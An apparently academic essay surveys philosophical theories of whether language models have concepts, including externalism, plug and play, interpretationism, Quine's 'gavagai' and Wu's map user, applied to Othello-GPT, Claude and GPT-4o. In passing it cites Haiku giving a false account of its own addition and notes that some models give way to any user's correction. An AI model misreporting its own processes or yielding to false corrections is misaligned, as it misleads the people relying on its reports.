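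By this standard, GPT-4o's bad verse is no reason to deny that it has the concept of rhyme. It misapplied a public word and seemed to recognise the mistake when asked about it. Social externalism also explains why we can call Haiku's account of its addition false, since the account is false only if "carry" has its classroom meaning there. Because Othello-GPT and the orbit network don't talk to anyone, they can't borrow concepts from other speakers.

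An externalist can deny that a parrot acquires a concept by repeating a public word, because a speaker who borrows a concept must also be disposed to bring her use of the word into line with that of experts. Researchers could test a model for this disposition by correcting one of its mistakes and then giving it new examples to classify. They should also give it false corrections, because a model that gives way to any user isn't deferring to experts. It is less clear what to conclude about a model that accepts a good correction but loses it when the conversation ends, as a person with severe amnesia would.

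A deeper objection is that a network whose only function is to predict text might represent the word "rash" without representing rashes. This follows from one account of representation, on which an internal state represents whatever its function is to track. The objection is weaker for a chatbot that has to diagnose patients, because that task does concern rashes. Developers now train models on many tasks that require more than matching human text.

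### Lavender by the front door

The philosopher Nicholas Shea sets a more demanding standard for human concepts, which Fisher illustrates with lavender in *Distinctively Human*. From the premise that lavender is a purple plant, someone can infer that some plants are purple, which is like rearranging words. To decide whether to plant lavender by her front door, she can also imagine how it would look there and how the bees would sound as she left the house. She uses the same concept in both kinds of thinking. Shea calls concepts "plug and play" devices because they plug into separate systems, such as those for sight, movement and emotion, and help to play out a scene.

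Fisher argues that language models fail this test because they can't see, smell or pick lavender, so they can't simulate doing so. She adds that they don't seem to store knowledge about lavender either, and only produce probable strings of words that happen to express facts. This last claim fits poorly with research on how models recall facts. As Beckmann and Queloz describe it, a layer's weights can respond to one feature by activating others. The direction for the Golden Gate Bridge might lead a layer to add

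$$0.9\,d_{\text{San Francisco}}+1.0\,d_{\text{opened in 1937}}+0.8\,d_{\text{designed by Joseph Strauss}}$$

where each $d$ is the direction for one fact. The numbers are only an illustration, but the intervention studies they cite support the general mechanism.

Fisher's point about the senses is stronger. Models have done badly at predicting how strongly people rate words as related to movement, though some models now accept images. Llama's way of adding months may be the closest any of the cases comes to plug and play. It used the same units as ordinary sums, so a word for a month drew on a special-purpose calculator, although this is still very different from imagining a garden.

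A strict version of the test would also exclude some people. Someone blind from birth can't picture purple, but can use the word well and reason about colours. In *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Shea replies to Fisher that we needn't make plug and play a condition of having concepts. He treats "concept" as a theoretical term that we can define more broadly or narrowly. A definition that required only the ability to combine representations freely would cover young children, and perhaps some animals and computers. He also suggests that a language model that has learned how colours resemble one another may already have a special-purpose system for simulating them.

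Under the wider definition, more systems have concepts, but we learn less about what a system can do with a concept by learning that it has one. Shea still sees a deep difference between people and current chatbots, because human thinking can combine information from many special-purpose systems in a single imagined situation.

### Attributions that earn their place by prediction

A different approach starts with why we attribute concepts and beliefs to anyone. In an example from *Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever, 2025), Alex goes to the kitchen and says she is getting pizza. We can predict what she will bring back without a physical model of her brain, which would be hopelessly complicated. Cappelen and Dever think that attributing mental states is useful because the attributions are true, for people and for language models. Interpretationists, by contrast, think that we are justified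 in attributing mental states as far as doing so helps us predict and explain behaviour. *Large Language Models* (van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2023) draws on the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Richard Rorty to ask when it would be reasonable to treat a model in this way, instead of asking whether it has "real" understanding.

On this view, if a system only ever reads decimal numerals, it makes no difference whether we attribute to it the concept of evenness or a last-digit rule. The choice matters in base three, where the two attributions lead to different predictions. If we attribute the concept of rhyme to GPT-4o, we can predict its definition of an ABAB scheme but not its verse. If we attribute Newton's law to the orbit network, we can predict the planets' positions, but we can also predict them by attributing a method for continuing ellipses, which is simpler and doesn't lead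 us to expect good answers about force.

Block's machine is an obvious problem for interpretationists. One could predict its replies very well by treating it as an intelligent person, yet it only looks them up. An interpretationist could reply that a good attribution should also help predict what happens when someone changes the machine's insides. Deleting one stored conversation would affect only that conversation, whereas replacing "France" with "China" inside Claude changed its answers to several different questions about the country, as one would predict by treating Claude as having a concept of France. This reply makes the view less simple, because attributing a concept now requires knowing about more than ordinary behaviour.

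### "Gavagai"

Even a large amount of behaviour may fit more than one interpretation. In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist trying to translate a completely unfamiliar language. A rabbit runs past and a local speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word might mean "undetached rabbit part", since a rabbit's parts are present whenever the rabbit is.

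Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points to a rabbit also points to a part of one. The linguist could point first to an ear and then to the tail, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A yes seems to favour "rabbit", because an ear and a tail are different parts. But a rival translation can also fit the answer if it changes another word:

| Local expression | First translation | Rival translation |
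|---|---|---|
| "gavagai" | rabbit | undetached rabbit part |
| "is the same as" | is the same as | belongs to the same animal as |

Both translations predict that the speaker will say yes. Quine argued that rival translations of a whole language could fit everything its speakers are disposed to say, and that no further fact would make one of them right. He called this the indeterminacy of translation.

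Quine's linguist couldn't look inside the speaker's head, whereas researchers can inspect and change a network's activity. Doing so rules out many rival descriptions. But rivals that an experiment can tell apart, such as evenness and the last-digit rule, were never indeterminate in Quine's sense.

Othello-GPT is a better parallel to the rabbit. Interventions on the network's activity showed that its coding of discs fits "mine" and "yours" better than "black" and "white". But "mine" could mean "belongs to the player about to move" or "is the same colour as the next disc to be played", and these descriptions apply to the same discs in every position. Any intervention that changes how the network codes a disc changes both together, so it cannot show which description is correct.

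Cappelen and Dever argue that researchers supply the labels for what they find inside networks. Suppose the picture that most activates a unit looks like a dog's snout. The picture is only a pattern of pixels until something makes it a picture of a snout, and measuring the unit's activity doesn't establish what makes it one. They compare this to discovering that a group of neurons arranged in the shape of Argentina fires whenever someone thinks about Aristotle. The shape wouldn't show that the person was thinking about Argentina.

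This criticism is strong against labels based only on what activates a unit. It is weaker when a label also predicts the effect of an intervention, as "spider" and "ant" did when researchers swapped the representations with those labels inside Claude. Those labels also came from the model's own vocabulary. But we still need to know what "spider" means when the model uses it, which is the same question the linguist faced. A social externalist would answer that it means what it means in English, but Quine would reply that the same doubt applies to English.

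Examining a model's internals therefore removes some of the uncertainty, and the rest is about which labels to choose. This remaining uncertainty applies to other people as much as to machines, so it gives us no special reason to deny that models have concepts.

Cappelen and Dever also warn against reading too much into what researchers fail to find. They imagine a speaker who builds sentences with rough shortcuts and corrects the shortcuts against grammatical rules stored elsewhere, perhaps only in the habits of her community. She would be following the rules even though no brain scan would find them at work while she spoke. By the same reasoning, Haiku can count as adding although it uses estimates and last digits, because training corrected its answers against the right sums. But this doesn't mean Haiku carried the 1, since that was a claim about a particular step.

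### Categories without a human name

The rival labels so far have all been human ones. Cappelen and Dever think that ChatGPT means by "Paris" what we mean by it, but that AI systems could also have contents that no human language expresses. In one of their examples, people in a community are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, crime reports and much else, and identifies a crucial factor linking some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure. The factor might be a known disease, or it might cut across "disease", "violence" and every other category we have.

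We could still introduce a word for it, such as "gloobish". But if the word only means "whatever makes the system's red light flash", we have learned nothing about the category. We would want "gloobish" to pick out the property itself, as the patient's word "arthritis" picks out a disease she can't define. Cappelen and Dever doubt this would be easy, because we don't know whether people can defer to a machine as they defer to one another.

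The pixel patterns that help image classifiers recognise cats but mean nothing to people are a serious candidate for such a category. However, the lack of a name is only weak evidence of one, as the relabelling of Othello-GPT's discs showed.

A sceptic may ask why something nobody can express should count as a content. Cappelen and Dever suggest looking at its role, such as explaining a system's actions, and finding the human content with the most similar role. In the classifier, the pixel patterns play some of the role that whiskers and ears play for us, but only in sorting photographs, so their resemblance to a human concept is slight.

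### From features to principles

Beckmann and Queloz divide understanding into three kinds. A system has *conceptual understanding* if it connects different appearances of the same thing, as the bridge feature does by responding to the bridge in English text, Greek text and photographs. *State-of-the-world understanding* connects such features into facts, for example that Marie Curie was a physicist. It also includes keeping track of a changing situation, as Othello-GPT does. *Principled understanding* replaces a collection of separate facts with a procedure that generates them all. Their main example is the small network that adds by rotation.

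In this framework, these kinds of understanding are levels, with principles at the top, but the systems don't reach the levels in order. The adding network has reached the top level although it has information about only 113 numbers. Claude can recall a vast range of facts but uses several partial methods to add. The framework is more useful for asking which kind of understanding a system has of a particular subject than for asking how high a level it has reached.

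Conceptual understanding is also hard to separate from factual knowledge. Beckmann and Queloz treat the connection between "cat" and "mammal" as part of the concept of a cat, and the connection between the Golden Gate Bridge and San Francisco as a fact about the world. On their account, however, a network stores both in the weights of the same kind of layer, and they describe nothing in the weights that marks the difference. Quine argued in 1951 that no sharp line separates truths about meaning from truths about the world. Beckmann and Queloz leave that debate aside, but conceptual role theorists can't, because they need to know which connections a model can lack while still having the concept.

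### The map user and the mapmaker

Wu asks what else a system can do once we grant that it has a working representation. She imagines two systems with the same map of six places. The map is a table recording which pairs of places have a passage between them, so it has

$$\frac{6\times5}{2}=15$$

entries. Both systems find routes by checking every place one passage away, then every place two passages away, and so on. The first route to reach the destination must be one of the shortest. Because we know why the method works, we can trust it on routes that nobody has tested. The systems aren't just repeating stored answers, and they may find routes that whoever made the map never noticed.

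Both systems then receive reports about another building with six places, stating for each of the 15 pairs of places whether there is a passage between them. One system, the mapmaker, enters the reports in a new table, while the other, the map user, keeps reasoning from its old table. Suppose the old building is a corridor running from A to F, and the new one has a passage from A to each of the other places and no other passages.

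| Question | Both systems, old building | Map user, new building | Mapmaker, new building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a passage from A to F? | no | no | yes |
| What is the shortest route from B to F? | B–C–D–E–F | B–C–D–E–F | B–A–F |

Before the reports arrived, the two systems would have given the same answers to every question about the old building, so no test of the old map, however long or difficult, could have shown which system was able to make a new one.

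Wu also distinguishes between learning a rule from a description and finding it in examples. In another of her cases, devices can have any combination of a trigger, a gate, a shield and a charge, and a rule such as "a trigger or a gate, and also a charge" determines which devices belong to a category. A system might apply any stated rule to all 16 combinations but be unable to work out the rule from labelled devices. Likewise, a chatbot that reads an explanation of force and a network that has to discover force from orbits face different tasks, so success at one doesn't establish success at the other.

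She applies these distinctions to several networks. Othello-GPT can use its representation of the board to predict moves, but this doesn't show that the trained network could learn another game by watching it. The training procedure produced that representation, and the finished network may be unable to learn a new one on its own. Similarly, the network that adds by rotation can apply its method to new sums, but this doesn't show that it could discover a different operation from a few examples. Wu treats the Golden Gate feature as evidence that the model can recognise the bridge, not that it can form a concept of an unfamiliar landmark.

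She claims only that a system could use a map perfectly without being able to make one, and one possible case is enough to show that. She built one of her systems to fail, which she says would matter if she were claiming that real models resemble the map user. She also doesn't claim that having a concept requires discovering it. Most people learned about force, contracts and even numbers from someone else, and few could have worked them out alone.

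### Where the verdicts agree

Beckmann and Queloz, and Wu, give their own verdicts on Othello-GPT and the Golden Gate feature. The other entries in the table come from applying each theory's condition to experiments its defenders mostly haven't discussed. "The orbit network" is the model whose answers about force followed no simple law.

None of the theories supports attributing the human concept of force to that network. Most support attributing the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge to Claude 3 Sonnet, at least in part; the exception is the strict plug-and-play test. The theories disagree about Othello-GPT and GPT-4o, mainly because social externalists count sharing a public word towards having a concept, while most of the others are based on what a system can do or how it works inside.

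| Theory or framework | Whose disc it is (Othello-GPT) | Force (orbit network) | Golden Gate Bridge (Claude 3 Sonnet) | Rhyme (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual role | yes, within the game | no | in part | in part |
| Social externalism | no shared word | no shared word | yes | yes, with partial understanding |
| Plug and play, as a strict test | no | no | not shown | not shown |
| Interpretationism | yes, it predicts moves | no, it mispredicts answers | yes | for definitions more than verses |
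| Alien content | a human category, once relabelled | possibly no human category | a human category | a human category |
| Three kinds of understanding | yes, of the state of the board | no principle found | yes, conceptual | no internal evidence |
| Applying versus acquiring | can apply it | application not shown | can recognise it | applies it unreliably |
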